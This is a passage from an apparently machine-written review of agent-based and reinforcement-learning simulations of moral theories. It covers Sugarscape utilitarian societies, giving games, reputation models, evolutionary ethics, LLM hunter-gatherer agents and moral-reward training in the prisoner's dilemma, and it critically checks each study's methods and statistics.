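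At the other end, societies tolerate a surprising amount of selfishness, but the label "80 per cent selfish" overstates how selfish the agents are. The program multiplies each neighbour's happiness by 1 − s before adding it to the total. At s = 0.8, an agent gives itself a weight of 0.8 and each neighbour 0.2, so ten neighbours have a combined weight of 2. The agent outweighs all ten only when s passes 10/11, or about 0.91. With four neighbours the threshold is 0.8, and with twenty it is about 0.95. Extinctions rise most steeply over the same range.

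The table also gives little support for a factor of exactly 0.5. No utilitarian society died out, but only 100 runs used that value. If the true extinction rate at 0.5 were 1.3 per cent, the same as at neighbouring values, the chance of no extinctions in 100 runs would still be about one in four. In the 500-seed study, Kremer-Herman and colleagues found that mostly altruistic societies did as well as utilitarian ones, and they acknowledge that equal weighting is not the only route to success. The sweep supports giving some weight to oneself and a fair amount to others, but it does not single out Bentham's principle that everybody counts the same.

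### Mixing utilitarians with egoists

Real societies contain people with different principles, so Kremer-Herman and colleagues also mixed utilitarians with egoists, again on 500 seeds. They raised the utilitarian share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of one percentage point. Once about 40 per cent of the starting agents were utilitarian, population and total wealth began to move towards those of a fully utilitarian society. At that share, more than half of the societies ended with more agents than they started with. At 60 per cent, about three-quarters did, and results varied much less from seed to seed.

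The change at 40 per cent is clear in population and wealth but less pronounced in survival. In the 100-seed study, 36 per cent of purely egoist societies ended larger than they began, so the chance of growth has risen from about one in three to more than one in two at this point. Time to live rose smoothly, with no threshold.

These percentages describe only the starting population, and one type may then outlive or outbreed the other. The published results are averages over everyone, so they do not show whether the egoists in a mixed society lived better than the utilitarians. In Danielson's tournament, the most successful strategy exploited naive cooperators. If egoists prosper here by exploiting utilitarians, a society could do well on average while every member had a reason to become an egoist.

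### Can a basic income replace good behaviour?

A designer of one system can't make everyone else's agents cooperate. In *A Little Bit Goes a Long Way* (2025), Milkowski, Gupta and Kremer-Herman therefore left the agents greedy and changed the simulated environment. Each agent received a fixed amount of sugar and spice at every timestep, an allowance modelled on universal basic income. The researchers tried different amounts on 200 random seeds.

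Without payments, 69 of the 200 greedy societies died out. A payment of one sugar and one spice cut this to 2, the same number as among utilitarian societies without payments. More societies died out with larger payments: 10 with two of each resource, 56 with three, 78 with four and 83 with ten.

Milkowski and colleagues attribute the reversal to disease. Illness raises an agent's metabolism, so without help the sick tend to starve. Generous payments keep them alive long enough to infect many others. When the payment was ten of each resource, about three-quarters of agents were ill. The small payment avoids this because metabolisms range from 1 to 4 for each resource, so it fully feeds only the agents with the lowest metabolisms.

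The comparison with utilitarians is not quite fair, because the payments are created from nothing rather than raised by tax. A society of 1,000 agents receives 2,000 extra units at every timestep, while the utilitarians had to live on what the land produced.

This study also introduced a measure of happiness that does not depend only on resources. It adds up five scores, each between −1 and 1, for conflict, family, health, friends and wealth relative to others. Killing can only lower an agent's happiness, so the highest possible total is 4. The agents do not use this measure to choose their actions, so it is a more independent test of utilitarian behaviour than counting sugar. Utilitarian societies averaged 2.15, and greedy societies without payments averaged 1.33.

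Most of that gap comes from counting extinct societies as zero. Only 131 of the 200 greedy societies survived to the end, and dividing 1.33 by that share gives an average of 2.03 among the survivors. The same correction raises the utilitarian figure only to 2.17. Life expectancy also rises, from 42 timesteps across all greedy societies to about 64 among those that survived. Utilitarian behaviour made a society much more likely to survive, but members of the surviving greedy societies were nearly as happy as those of the surviving utilitarian ones.

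Averages over the living have another defect, which is that they improve whenever an unhappy agent dies. In the greedy societies that survived, the average health score was almost exactly 1, the maximum, because nearly all the sick had died in the murderous period. Under the largest payment, the sick stayed alive and pulled the average below zero. Milkowski and colleagues call the amount of disease horrific and describe the smaller payment as palliative care that does not prolong a tortured existence. Whether a sick agent's extra years are good or bad for it is a moral question, and judging societies by these averages assumes the extra years are bad.

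### When combat pays more

The basic income worked in a world where killing brought little reward. In a second 2025 study, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski, in *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, made combat easier and more profitable. They raised the number of tribes from three to four, which gives each agent more potential victims, and the limit on loot from two to three. Greedy agents received either nothing or one sugar and one spice per timestep. This table gives the number of societies, out of 200, that died out:

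| Tribes | Loot limit | Greedy, no income | Greedy, with income | Utilitarian, no income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

One extra unit of loot did far more damage than one extra tribe. With both changes, only 49 of the 200 greedy societies with a basic income survived. All 800 utilitarian societies survived and ended with more agents than they started with.

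The utilitarians still killed sometimes, but in the first 25 timesteps their combat deaths, as a share of population, were about half those of the greedy agents. The difference comes from how each type scores a killing. For a greedy agent, raising the limit from two to three makes a victim's cell 50% more rewarding. A utilitarian weighs that extra unit against everything the victim would lose, so the higher limit seldom changes its decision.

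This is the strongest result in the series because, when the researchers changed the incentives, the utilitarian societies held up and the alternative failed. It is narrower than it looks, though, because the rules of combat make killing wasteful and a utilitarian avoids waste. A greedy agent with a simple rule against killing might have done just as well, and comparing the two would show how much of the benefit comes from the whole calculus.

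Kremer-Herman and Milkowski also report that a basic income or utilitarian behaviour roughly doubled life expectancy in the world with four tribes and a loot limit of two. Much of this difference again comes from counting extinct societies as zeros. Only 97 of the 200 greedy societies without a basic income survived, so leaving out the extinct ones would also roughly double the average life expectancy for that group.

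### Agents that change how selfish they are

In all these experiments, an agent's selfishness stayed fixed for life. Kremer-Herman and Jiang, in *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), let it change with circumstances. At the end of each turn, an agent compares its time to live with that of the turn before. If it has fallen, the agent raises its selfishness factor by 0.01, and otherwise lowers it by the same amount.

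Across 200 seeds, the change helped agents that started at either extreme. Extinctions fell from 89 to 26 among egoist societies and from 83 to 61 among altruist societies. Utilitarian societies did slightly worse, with 13 extinctions instead of none. Kremer-Herman and Jiang conclude that utilitarians are better off staying as they are, and think the dynamic utilitarians did worse because their selfishness fell away from the best balance during the murderous period.

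This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier sweep, in which societies with a factor of 0.1 or 0.2 survived about as reliably as those at 0.5. It is also puzzling that so many dynamic altruists died out, since one bad turn lifts an agent to 0.01, and societies fixed at such low values almost always survived. The updating rule may be the reason, because an altruist whose position improves goes straight back to 0, where it will again die for a trivial favour. At any moment, part of the population may therefore be at 0, the only fatal value.

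The researchers also report that the dynamic egoists settled at an average selfishness of about 52 per cent, close to the utilitarian 50. But this average counts extinct societies as having zero selfishness. Among the 174 societies that survived, it would be about 60 per cent. For altruists, the same correction raises the reported 25 per cent to about 36. The agents became less extreme but did not converge on the utilitarian 50 per cent.

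Fixed altruists and egoists also died out less often in this study than in the 2024 sweep. Altruists died out in about 42 per cent of runs, down from 67, and egoists in about 45 per cent, down from 62. The group had moved to a newer release of its software and warns that results differ somewhat between releases. Utilitarians came out ahead under both releases, but the size of their lead clearly depends on details of the program.

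### Do utilitarian societies really do best?

The main test puts each simulated society into one of three classes. A society is "better" if it ends with more than the 250 agents it started with, "worse" if it ends with 250 or fewer, and "extinct" if nobody is left. A crowded society of 251 hungry agents would therefore rank above a comfortable one of 249. The test is reasonable for telling the extremes apart, since extinction is bad on almost any view, but it is much less useful for judging which of two surviving societies is better to live in.

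Kremer-Herman and colleagues argue that their measures, if anything, favour greedy agents, because Sugarscape mostly records resources. That is true of average wealth, on which the greedy societies did win, but not of population. A larger population needs food to reach many agents, and utilitarian agents choose their moves partly by how much food their neighbours will get. Population is therefore close to what the utilitarians were already trying to increase.

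The researchers equate welfare with resources, which they concede captures only a fraction of what Bentham meant by pleasure. Their agents cannot, for example, choose to stay at home when ill to protect others unless doing so gains them sugar or spice. The researchers also concede that, since they define happiness economically, it is not surprising that his calculus produces economic success. They propose adding a third resource, called "nice", which agents would earn by behaving ethically. However, somebody would have to decide in advance which behaviour earns it, and a theory that matched that decision would score well by design.

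The most serious moral objection concerns agents whose deaths benefit others. Suppose a starving agent could reach the only rich cell nearby, but ten neighbours would each gain 3 units if it stayed away. If it stayed away, the agent would lose 20 units and die. The neighbours would gain 30 units in total, so a utilitarian agent stays away. Kremer-Herman and colleagues describe this as a democratic process in which doomed agents can protest loudly and still lose. The agents don't actually vote, though, because the agent that is moving estimates everyone's happiness and adds it up. No agent can veto the result, and no right to life limits what the others can gain.

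The researchers call the scenario unsettling and recognise it as a central criticism of utilitarianism. They reply that their aim is to evaluate ethical theories "as proposed, not as we wish they could be". That is a fair defence of the program, but their measures don't distinguish agents who died because others outweighed them from agents who died of other causes, so a reader can't tell how often it happened. They also didn't try another aggregation rule. Changing the selfishness factor alters the weight an agent gives itself, but every version still adds up gains and losses, so many small gains can outweigh a life. A society that followed maximin would have been a more informative comparison than one of pure egoists.

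The causes of the results are also less certain than the researchers' accounts suggest. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) calls the full version of Sugarscape a "black box", in which even someone who knows all the rules can't fully trace why an outcome occurs. Needless self-sacrifice, which the formula does predict, is a plausible reason for the collapse of altruist societies. Counting the sacrifices, or forbidding them and rerunning the same seeds, would test this directly.

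Kremer-Herman and colleagues write that utilitarian societies "definitively outperform" the rest, but elsewhere they say that Bentham's utilitarianism "does not solve ethics". Kremer-Herman and Gupta do not claim that it is the best theory. Kremer-Herman and colleagues also call their simulated world a reasonably faithful model of human society, whereas *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025), a review of the field, classes Sugarscape as a thought experiment that does not model any particular society.

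The group plans to program other theories, including Aristotle's virtue ethics, which would give utilitarianism stronger competition. The group's own list of its work, Digital Terraria Lab's *Publications*, ends with the 2025 studies of conflict and changing selfishness. Gupta and Kremer-Herman organised a workshop at the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026 on the questions that Sugarscape leaves open after thirty years. Its description, Digital Terraria Lab's *Open Research Questions in Sugarscape After 30 Years* (2026), lists basic income, ethical behaviour, greed, depression and taxation among recent topics. Other researchers have begun to use the model for related questions. *You Only Align Once*, for example, investigates whether a few cooperative "seed agents" can spread cooperation through a population.

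## Do other artificial societies favour welfare maximisers?

In other artificial societies, welfare maximisers do well when they live with other welfare maximisers, but in mixed populations they can end up poorer than agents who give less. The Sugarscape studies could not have detected this because they reported averages over everyone in a society. Several other research groups have built societies with different rules and tracked each kind of agent separately.

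### Effective altruists in a giving game

*The paradox of effective altruism*, by Kopczewski and Okhrimenko, makes the clearest case against welfare maximisers. The effective altruism movement urges people to give where their money will do the most good. The paper's simulation turns that idea into a rule for a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say.

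A game lasts eight rounds. In each round, every agent receives between 10 and 100 tokens and a new random partner, and decides how many tokens to keep and how many to pass to the partner. Each token kept is worth the round's "hold value" to the agent, and each token passed is worth the round's "pass value" to the partner. The program draws both values at random from 1 to 10 and uses the same two for everyone in that round.

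The welfare maximisers, whom Kopczewski and Okhrimenko call effective altruists, pass all their tokens when the pass value is higher and keep them all when the hold value is higher. Unconditional altruists pass a fixed share of their tokens whatever the values are, as in tithing, the religious custom of giving away a tenth of one's income. A third type passes a random number of tokens and serves as a baseline. The researchers ran each type alone, with 1,000 agents, and then mixed all three in equal numbers. They repeated each simulation 100 times.

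A two-round example shows what happens when the types meet. Suppose every agent gets 50 tokens per round. In one round the hold value is 2 and the pass value 6, and in the other they are reversed. A welfare maximiser passes all its tokens in the first of these rounds, which gives its partner 300, and keeps all of them in the other, which gives itself 300. A tither always keeps 45 tokens and passes 5. Over both rounds it keeps 90 + 270 = 360 for itself and gives its partner 30 + 10 = 40. Adding what each agent keeps to what its partner gives produces these totals:

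| | Partner is a welfare maximiser | Partner is a tither |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare maximiser receives | 600 | 340 |
| Tither receives | 660 | 400 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the welfare maximiser as the cooperator. An agent gets 60 more by tithing than by maximising welfare, whoever its partner is, but two tithers get 400 each, while two welfare maximisers would get 600 each.

The simulation followed the same pattern. When each type lived separately, the welfare maximisers became richer than either of the other types. In the mixed society, they did worse than unconditional altruists who gave away 1 per cent or 20 per cent of their tokens. Kopczewski and Okhrimenko acknowledge that the 1 per cent givers are predators, who donate almost nothing and collect donations from others.

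They also report that welfare maximisers did worse than agents who gave away half, which is hard to reconcile with the rules. Since partners are random, every type should receive about the same in gifts, so the type that keeps the most should end up richest. Averaged over all possible hold and pass values, a welfare maximiser keeps about 3.5 units per token. An agent that gives away a share t keeps 5.5(1 − t), so it comes out ahead only if t is below about 36 per cent. One that gives away half keeps 2.75 units and should end up poorer. The program may contain a rule or an error that the published description leaves out. The arithmetic does support the finding about less generous givers, but they win because they give less, not because their giving is unconditional.

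### Why the gap between rich and poor widens

Kopczewski and Okhrimenko also found that when agents started with unequal endowments, inequality grew in a society of welfare maximisers and fell in a society of unconditional altruists.

Suppose one partner has 90 tokens and the other 10, with a hold value of 2 and a pass value of 6. Two welfare maximisers swap everything, so the partner who started with more ends with 60 and the other with 540, and the ratio between them is still nine to one. Two tithers end with 168 and 72, a ratio of a little more than two to one, because each now has a blend of both endowments, which never happens between welfare maximisers. Token values also change from round to round, so an agent that happens to have many tokens in a lucrative round pulls further ahead.

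If everyone starts with the same number of tokens, swapping them does not reduce equality. In an early version of the simulation with equal endowments, the society of welfare maximisers was both the richest and the most equal. Kopczewski and Okhrimenko call this outcome a utopia. It requires equal starting wealth and a population of only welfare maximisers.

The result depends on the assumption that the welfare a token brings, represented by the hold and pass values, does not vary with how much the recipient already has. Most utilitarians would reject this assumption. Effective altruists usually argue that people should give to the poor because an extra pound does more for someone who has little. If welfare were the square root of a person's tokens, for example, partners with 90 and 10 tokens would have a total welfare of about 12.6, and an even split would raise it to 14.1. A welfare maximiser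 with 90 tokens would then give away 40, closing the gap. The simulation shows that maximising total wealth can increase inequality, which is a weaker claim than saying that maximising welfare can.

Kopczewski and Okhrimenko say that they are criticising only effective altruism's emphasis on efficiency. They go further in their conclusion, where they describe a society of effective altruists as the most unequal and the least robust. But in their results, inequality rose more among the random givers. The simulation also did not test robustness directly. Nobody in it dies, has children or changes strategy, so the number of welfare maximisers stays the same even as they become poorer than their neighbours.

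### When reputation rewards generosity

Generous agents do much better when others remember what they did. In *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, Hegde, Agarwal and Rao built a society in which every agent holds an opinion, from 0 to 1, of every other agent. In most encounters, two neighbours each choose how far to cooperate, from 0 to 1. Full cooperation takes 2 units from an agent and gives its partner 5. Agents cooperate more with those their neighbours think well of.

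About one time in twenty, an agent instead gets the chance to give 20 units to a neighbour or steal 20 from one. Each agent has a fixed "level of ethics", which is the probability that it gives. News of the act reaches 80 per cent of the population. In the standard settings, a gift raises the giver's standing with each agent that hears of it by 0.01, and a theft lowers the thief's by 0.03.

Stealing was profitable at first, but the more ethical agents overtook the thieves after between 54 and 165 rounds, depending on how strongly opinions reacted. After 1,500 rounds, an agent's wealth rose steeply with its level of ethics, because agents with good reputations received more cooperation and were less likely to be robbed. Even in societies where 90 of the 100 agents mostly stole, total wealth rose with the level of ethics of the other ten.

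The paper's agents use both virtue ethics and utilitarianism to judge each other after an ordinary encounter. The virtue standard raises an agent's reputation by 0.004 if the agent cooperated at a level above 0.5 and lowers it by 0.004 otherwise. The utilitarian standard raises it by 0.002 if the encounter increased the pair's combined wealth and lowers it by 0.002 otherwise.

The utilitarian standard, as programmed, hardly distinguishes good conduct from bad. If two agents cooperate at levels c₀ and c₁, their combined gain is 3(c₀ + c₁), which is positive whenever either cooperates. An agent that contributes nothing therefore gets utilitarian credit for its partner's generosity. Gifts and thefts only transfer wealth, so Hegde and colleagues judge them by the virtue standard alone. They report no runs with either standard switched off, so their results don't show which theory is better for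 judging conduct.

Hegde and colleagues also studied how rewards and penalties affect the incentive to behave well. When gifts changed reputations more than thefts did, the least ethical agents had the most to gain from becoming slightly more ethical. When thefts counted for more, agents who were already fairly ethical had the most to gain. The researchers suggest that rewarding good conduct may work better than punishing bad conduct. They inferred this from differences in wealth between agents, since no agent could change its level of ethics.

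### Scoring behaviour that has evolved

In an evolutionary simulation, the programmer does not have to give the agents a moral theory. Behaviours spread if the agents that carry them leave more descendants, and the experimenter judges the results afterwards. Mascaro, Korb and Nicholson used this method in *Suicide as an evolutionary stable strategy* (2001) to study suicides that help others survive. They found that such behaviour can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it is common, rare alternatives cannot displace it. They then studied rape and abortion in *Parental Investment and Reproductive Strategies* (2002), and the 2010 book *Evolving Ethics* brought the work together.

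The team treated whether a behaviour can evolve and whether it is good as separate questions. In *Evolving Ethics*, a review of the book, Stocker explains that for the rape experiments the team assumed that the behaviour is inherited and benefits those who carry it. Its spread in the simulation is therefore no evidence that people inherit it. By the utilitarian score, rape was wrong in every condition the team tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* similarly distinguishes explaining how moral behaviour arose from justifying a moral claim.

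The difficulty is knowing what the score includes. According to Lasquety-Reyes, in a completed rape the victim loses 70 units and the attacker gains 5, a net loss of 65 before counting the effects of any child. If someone prevents the attack, the intended victim loses 10 units and the attacker loses 75, of which the program labels 60 a "health effect" and 15 "utility". If the score includes both, prevention produces a loss of 85 units and looks worse than letting the attack happen. If it includes only utility, the loss is 25 and prevention looks much better. Lasquety-Reyes finds it unclear whether health and utility are meant to be the same thing. Deterrence or the losses from raising a child could reverse the first comparison, but readers need to know what the score includes before drawing any moral conclusion from it.

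The test also doesn't match the theory. The team adopted act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own consequences. But they compared total health in populations with and without a behaviour, which measures the effect of the practice as a whole. Abortion might raise total health during a famine even though many individual abortions lowered it, and an act utilitarian would want to distinguish the abortions that raised it from those that lowered it.

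The team's reasons for using utilitarianism were partly practical. Mascaro and colleagues wrote in 2001 that it offers a "direct and computationally clear" measure of ethical value. Lasquety-Reyes reports that the team also believes the theory is right, and thinks rival theories can't be simulated until computers understand language. He rejects the claim about rival theories. The ease of computing a score is no reason to think it measures what matters morally. Sterner (2012), in *Agent-based computer simulation and ethics*, adds that the team's book leaves out the extensive empirical evidence on suicide, rape and abortion, which might have given the numbers some support.

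A later model avoids inventing utilities but has a related problem. Spronck and Berendsen (2009), in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, let 200 agents evolve rules for when to wander, forage, steal or share. They classed stealing as harmful to society and sharing as altruistic, and counted a society as ethical if its members avoided harmful acts. Ethical behaviour evolved only under particular settings of family relations and reputation. But a theft moves 25 units of health from one agent to another and leaves the total unchanged. A utilitarian might approve of a theft that saves a starving agent by taking from a well-fed one, but under this classification every theft is harmful.

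### Language models as hunter-gatherers

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, replaced fixed rules with a language model in a simulated prehistoric society described in text. Agents can gather plants, hunt, share food, send messages, rob, fight and reproduce. The model generates each agent's actions using a description of its moral type. Universal agents help anyone and harm no one, reciprocal agents help those who help in return, kin-focused agents help only family, and selfish agents help nobody. Children inherit their parents' type.

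Every run began with two agents of each type. The researchers changed one condition at a time and counted the runs in which at least one member of a type was alive at step 80:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

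The published version, *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026), attributes the baseline result to free-riding. Kin-focused agents benefited from the universal agents' help early on and used the surplus for their own children, until the family was large enough to support itself. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents hunted together and shut out free-riders, while selfish agents sometimes killed each other as competitors.

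Zhou and colleagues emphasise what they call the cost of moral judgement. Agents that help selectively must work out who deserves help, and they sometimes get it wrong. Universal agents avoid this problem, which may be why they survived in all four runs with hidden types. But with so few runs, the evidence is weak. Universal agents survived in eight of the twelve baseline and hidden-type runs. If hiding the types had made no difference, those eight would have included all four hidden-type runs about 14 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues also say that universal agents lead in the setting with less time to communicate, although reciprocal agents survived in more of those runs.

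The decline of the kin-focused agents is better supported. They survived in six of eight baseline runs but in none of the four runs with scarce food, a split that would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the baseline with two other language models, kin-focused agents were again the dominant type in most runs. The researchers did not repeat the other three settings with those models.

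The study offers some evidence that impartial concern can survive among less generous neighbours, but it did not test welfare maximisation, because none of its four types is a utilitarian. The universal agents care about everyone but refuse to harm anyone, even when exploited, whereas a utilitarian would rob a well-fed agent to save two starving ones if that raised total welfare.

### Why the verdicts differ

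Differences in who benefits from generosity explain much of the disagreement. In the two-round example, a welfare maximiser keeps 60 less than a tither but gives its partner 260 more. With random partners, both types are equally likely to receive the larger gift, so the welfare maximiser always ends up 60 behind. If a welfare maximiser's chance of meeting another welfare maximiser is higher than a tither's by r, it receives 260r more in gifts on average. It then does better than the tither when r is above 60/260, or about 0.23.

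Family ties and reputations can create such a margin, because they direct help towards those who give it. Hegde and colleagues included a reputation effect in their agents' decisions, and Spronck and Berendsen's agents became ethical only under certain settings of family relations or reputation. Kopczewski and Okhrimenko's agents have no memory, relatives or choice of partner, so the margin is always zero and generosity is unlikely to benefit the agent who shows it.

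Exploiters matter for the same reason. A society made up only of welfare maximisers has none, and these societies came out ahead in both the giving game and Sugarscape. The result in the giving game was almost guaranteed, because each choice affects the total separately and a welfare maximiser always makes the choice that adds more. In Sugarscape, a choice also affects who survives and what food is left, so their success there was less predictable.

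Agents' starting wealth affects how we should interpret later gaps in wealth. Hegde and colleagues gave every agent 100 units, and the difference between the richest and the poorest grew to about 4,000, compared with about 500 when agents could not give or steal. Agents' conduct and its effect on their reputations explain most of that gap. In the giving game, by contrast, agents receive unequal endowments by chance, and a welfare maximiser's rule does not even them out.

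Changing the outcome measure can reverse the conclusion even when nothing else changes. If a fraction q of the agents in the two-round example are welfare maximisers and partners are random, average wealth is 400 + 200q, so each additional welfare maximiser makes the society richer. But a tither is always 60 better off than a welfare maximiser. Kopczewski and Okhrimenko treat the welfare maximisers' lower wealth as a weakness of their strategy. A utilitarian could accept it because total wealth is higher, at least while the mix of strategies stays the same. If agents copied their richer neighbours, the welfare maximisers would gradually disappear and average wealth would fall from 600 to 400, which a utilitarian would also have to count as a failure.

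## What do agents learn when the reward is a moral theory?

Agents trained on a utilitarian reward learn to cooperate consistently in the prisoner's dilemma, and selfish learners exploit them. In most of the artificial societies described so far, programmers fixed the agents' rules in advance. In reinforcement learning, the programmer writes only the reward, a number the agent receives after each action, and the agent finds its own rule. It starts by acting more or less at random. After each action, it adjusts its estimate of the discounted reward that action leads to in that situation, and it gradually shifts to the actions with the highest estimates.

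An experimenter can tell a faulty reward from failed training by working out which behaviour would earn the most reward and comparing it with what the agent does. In small games, they can do this by hand.

### Moral learners in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had pairs of learners play the prisoner's dilemma 10,000 times in a row. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1. A selfish learner's reward is its own payoff, while the other learners' rewards represent moral theories:

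- The utilitarian reward is the sum of the two payoffs.
- The deontological reward, which stands for theories that judge acts by rules, is a penalty of 5 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round.
- The equality reward is 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum.
- The kindness reward is 5 for cooperating, whatever the opponent does.

A fifth moral learner received a reward that combined equality and kindness in equal parts. The table lists the rewards that depend on both players' payoffs. It also includes the worse-off player's payoff, which none of these learners maximised.

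| Learner's move | Opponent's move | Own payoff | Sum | Equality | Worse-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Whatever the opponent does, cooperating adds 1 to the players' combined payoff, while defecting adds 1 to the learner's own. A utilitarian learner should therefore always cooperate and a selfish one always defect. They ended up doing so in all 100 runs, which leaves the utilitarian with a payoff of 1 per round and its opponent with 4.

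A utilitarian might accept this, since a total of 5 is better than the 4 that mutual defection would produce. But it could do better by retaliating, for example by copying its opponent's last move. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Tennant and colleagues used, steady cooperation would then be worth 30 to a selfish opponent and steady defection only 22. The opponent would have a reason to cooperate, and the total would rise to 6 per round. Utilitarianism therefore doesn't require agents to put up with exploitation. The learning method treats the opponent as part of the environment, so the agent doesn't work out how its moves will change what the opponent learns.

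The deontological learner also cooperated with selfish opponents every time, although its norm does not require this. Both moves earn a reward of 0 after an opponent has defected, so the cooperation probably resulted from how the program breaks ties.

The equality learner had two separate problems. It exploited cooperators in 15 to 20 per cent of runs, earning a reward of 0.4 when it could have earned 1. This was a failure of learning, and Tennant and colleagues found that longer training slowly corrected it. When two equality learners met, they ended in mutual defection half the time. The reward itself caused this problem, because mutual defection, which gives both players 2, is as equal as mutual cooperation, which gives both 3.

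Selfish learners made mistakes too. In the volunteer's dilemma, a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 4 each, a lone cooperator gets 2 and two defectors get 1 each. A selfish learner should always defect against a reliable cooperator, but it did so in only 56 or 57 per cent of runs. In the stag hunt, two cooperators get 5 each, a lone defector gets 4, two defectors get 2 each and a lone cooperator gets 1. Here a selfish learner should cooperate with a cooperator, but it defected in up to 43 per cent of runs.

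The likely reason is that opponents move at random early in training, and against a random opponent both moves average 3 in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting averages 3 and cooperating 2, so the learner gets a clear signal. The moral learners are therefore exploited less often in the volunteer's dilemma partly because their opponents learn poorly.

In all three games, the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed learners behaved almost identically, so the experiment gives no grounds for choosing among their theories. A maximin learner, by contrast, should cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, according to the table's last column, so a selfish opponent could not exploit it for long. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) tests maximin, which it associates with the philosopher John Rawls, in a different simulated society.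 Over 2,000 episodes, the helping norms that more than 90 per cent of maximin agents adopted were more general and more often used than those in societies of baseline agents.

### When agents can choose their partners

The learners in these experiments had fixed partners, but in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let learners choose their partners. In each of 30,000 episodes, each of 16 agents looked at what the others did last, picked a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The populations mixed selfish agents with moral ones and with antisocial ones, such as an "anti-utilitarian" whose reward is the negative of the sum of the payoffs.

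Some types of moral agent steered selfish agents towards cooperation, and the payoffs suggest how. In this version, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets nothing. A utilitarian that cooperates earns a reward of 6 with a cooperator but only 4 with a defector, so it has a reason to avoid agents that have just defected. A selfish agent that wants utilitarian partners must therefore cooperate at least some of the time.

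Partner choice may produce much of the cooperation even without moral agents. Tennant and colleagues cite earlier research in which a purely selfish population began to cooperate once its members could choose partners. The utilitarian reward adds up only the two players' payoffs, so an agent choosing a partner gives no weight to the other 14 members of its society.

### Training a language model on moral rewards

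Language models have moral leanings before anyone trains them on a reward of this kind. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried to change how Gemma2-2b-it, a model small enough to run on individual devices, plays the prisoner's dilemma. They gave the model the payoffs and the previous moves, labelled the options "action1" and "action2", and asked for the move that would earn the most points. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, with five random seeds for each reward. The deontological penalty was 3, and the penalty for any answer other than the two labels was 6.

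The model learned to defect when it was trained on its own payoff against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. Defection is the right choice in a single round but a poor one here, because steady defection soon earns 1 per round and steady cooperation earns 3. Training probably rewarded each answer only for its immediate payoff, not for the moves it would provoke. With the utilitarian reward, the model learned to cooperate. With the deontological reward, it almost never defected against a cooperator. Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. In later tests, these models behaved much like those trained only on moral rewards.

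The researchers then tested the models on four other games, using new labels for the moves. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, even in a game where players must defect to get the highest total. It had failed to learn to maximise the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, "maximise the total" and "always cooperate" lead to the same moves, so training could not teach the model the difference.

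The model may have learned an even simpler rule based on the two training labels, since its behaviour changed when the researchers swapped their meanings. With the new labels, "action3" meant cooperate and "action4" meant defect, so a habit of choosing the lower number would also have looked like cooperation. Training on several games with different best moves, and shuffling the labels each time, would make such shortcuts less rewarding.

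The deontological model followed its norm much more consistently across the new games. Its norm is also easier to apply, since the agent only has to remember the opponent's last move. To compute a utilitarian reward, the trainer must know or estimate everyone's payoff.

### Dividing the decision between theories

Designers may not be sure which moral theory is right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory a credence (the designers' degree of belief in it) and a function that scores actions by their "choiceworthiness". The simplest policy is to multiply each theory's score by its credence, add up the results and take the action with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

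Ecoffet and Lehman test agents in grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can divert it onto a track where it will hit one. The utilitarian scores are –1 for diverting the trolley and –X for doing nothing. The deontological scores count only harm that the agent causes, so diverting the trolley scores –1 and doing nothing scores 0.

Suppose X is 5 and the credence in utilitarianism is p. Diverting scores –1 and doing nothing scores –5p, so the agent diverts the trolley if p is above 0.2. If both deontological scores are multiplied by ten, deontology still ranks the two actions the same way, but the agent diverts the trolley only if p is above about 0.71. An agent with equal credence in both theories would save the five under the first scale and let them die under the second. Neither theory determines how its units compare with the other's.

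To avoid this problem, Ecoffet and Lehman tried two kinds of voting. In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory and casts votes from a fixed budget. The system multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, and the action with the most votes wins. In a single trolley problem, both programs used all their votes, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and had no information about how many people the second would threaten, the programs sometimes saved votes, and the number of people began to affect the result.

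Nash voting also rejected compromises. In another test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | –1 | –4 |
| Divert towards two people | –2 | –1 |
| Do nothing | –X | 0 |

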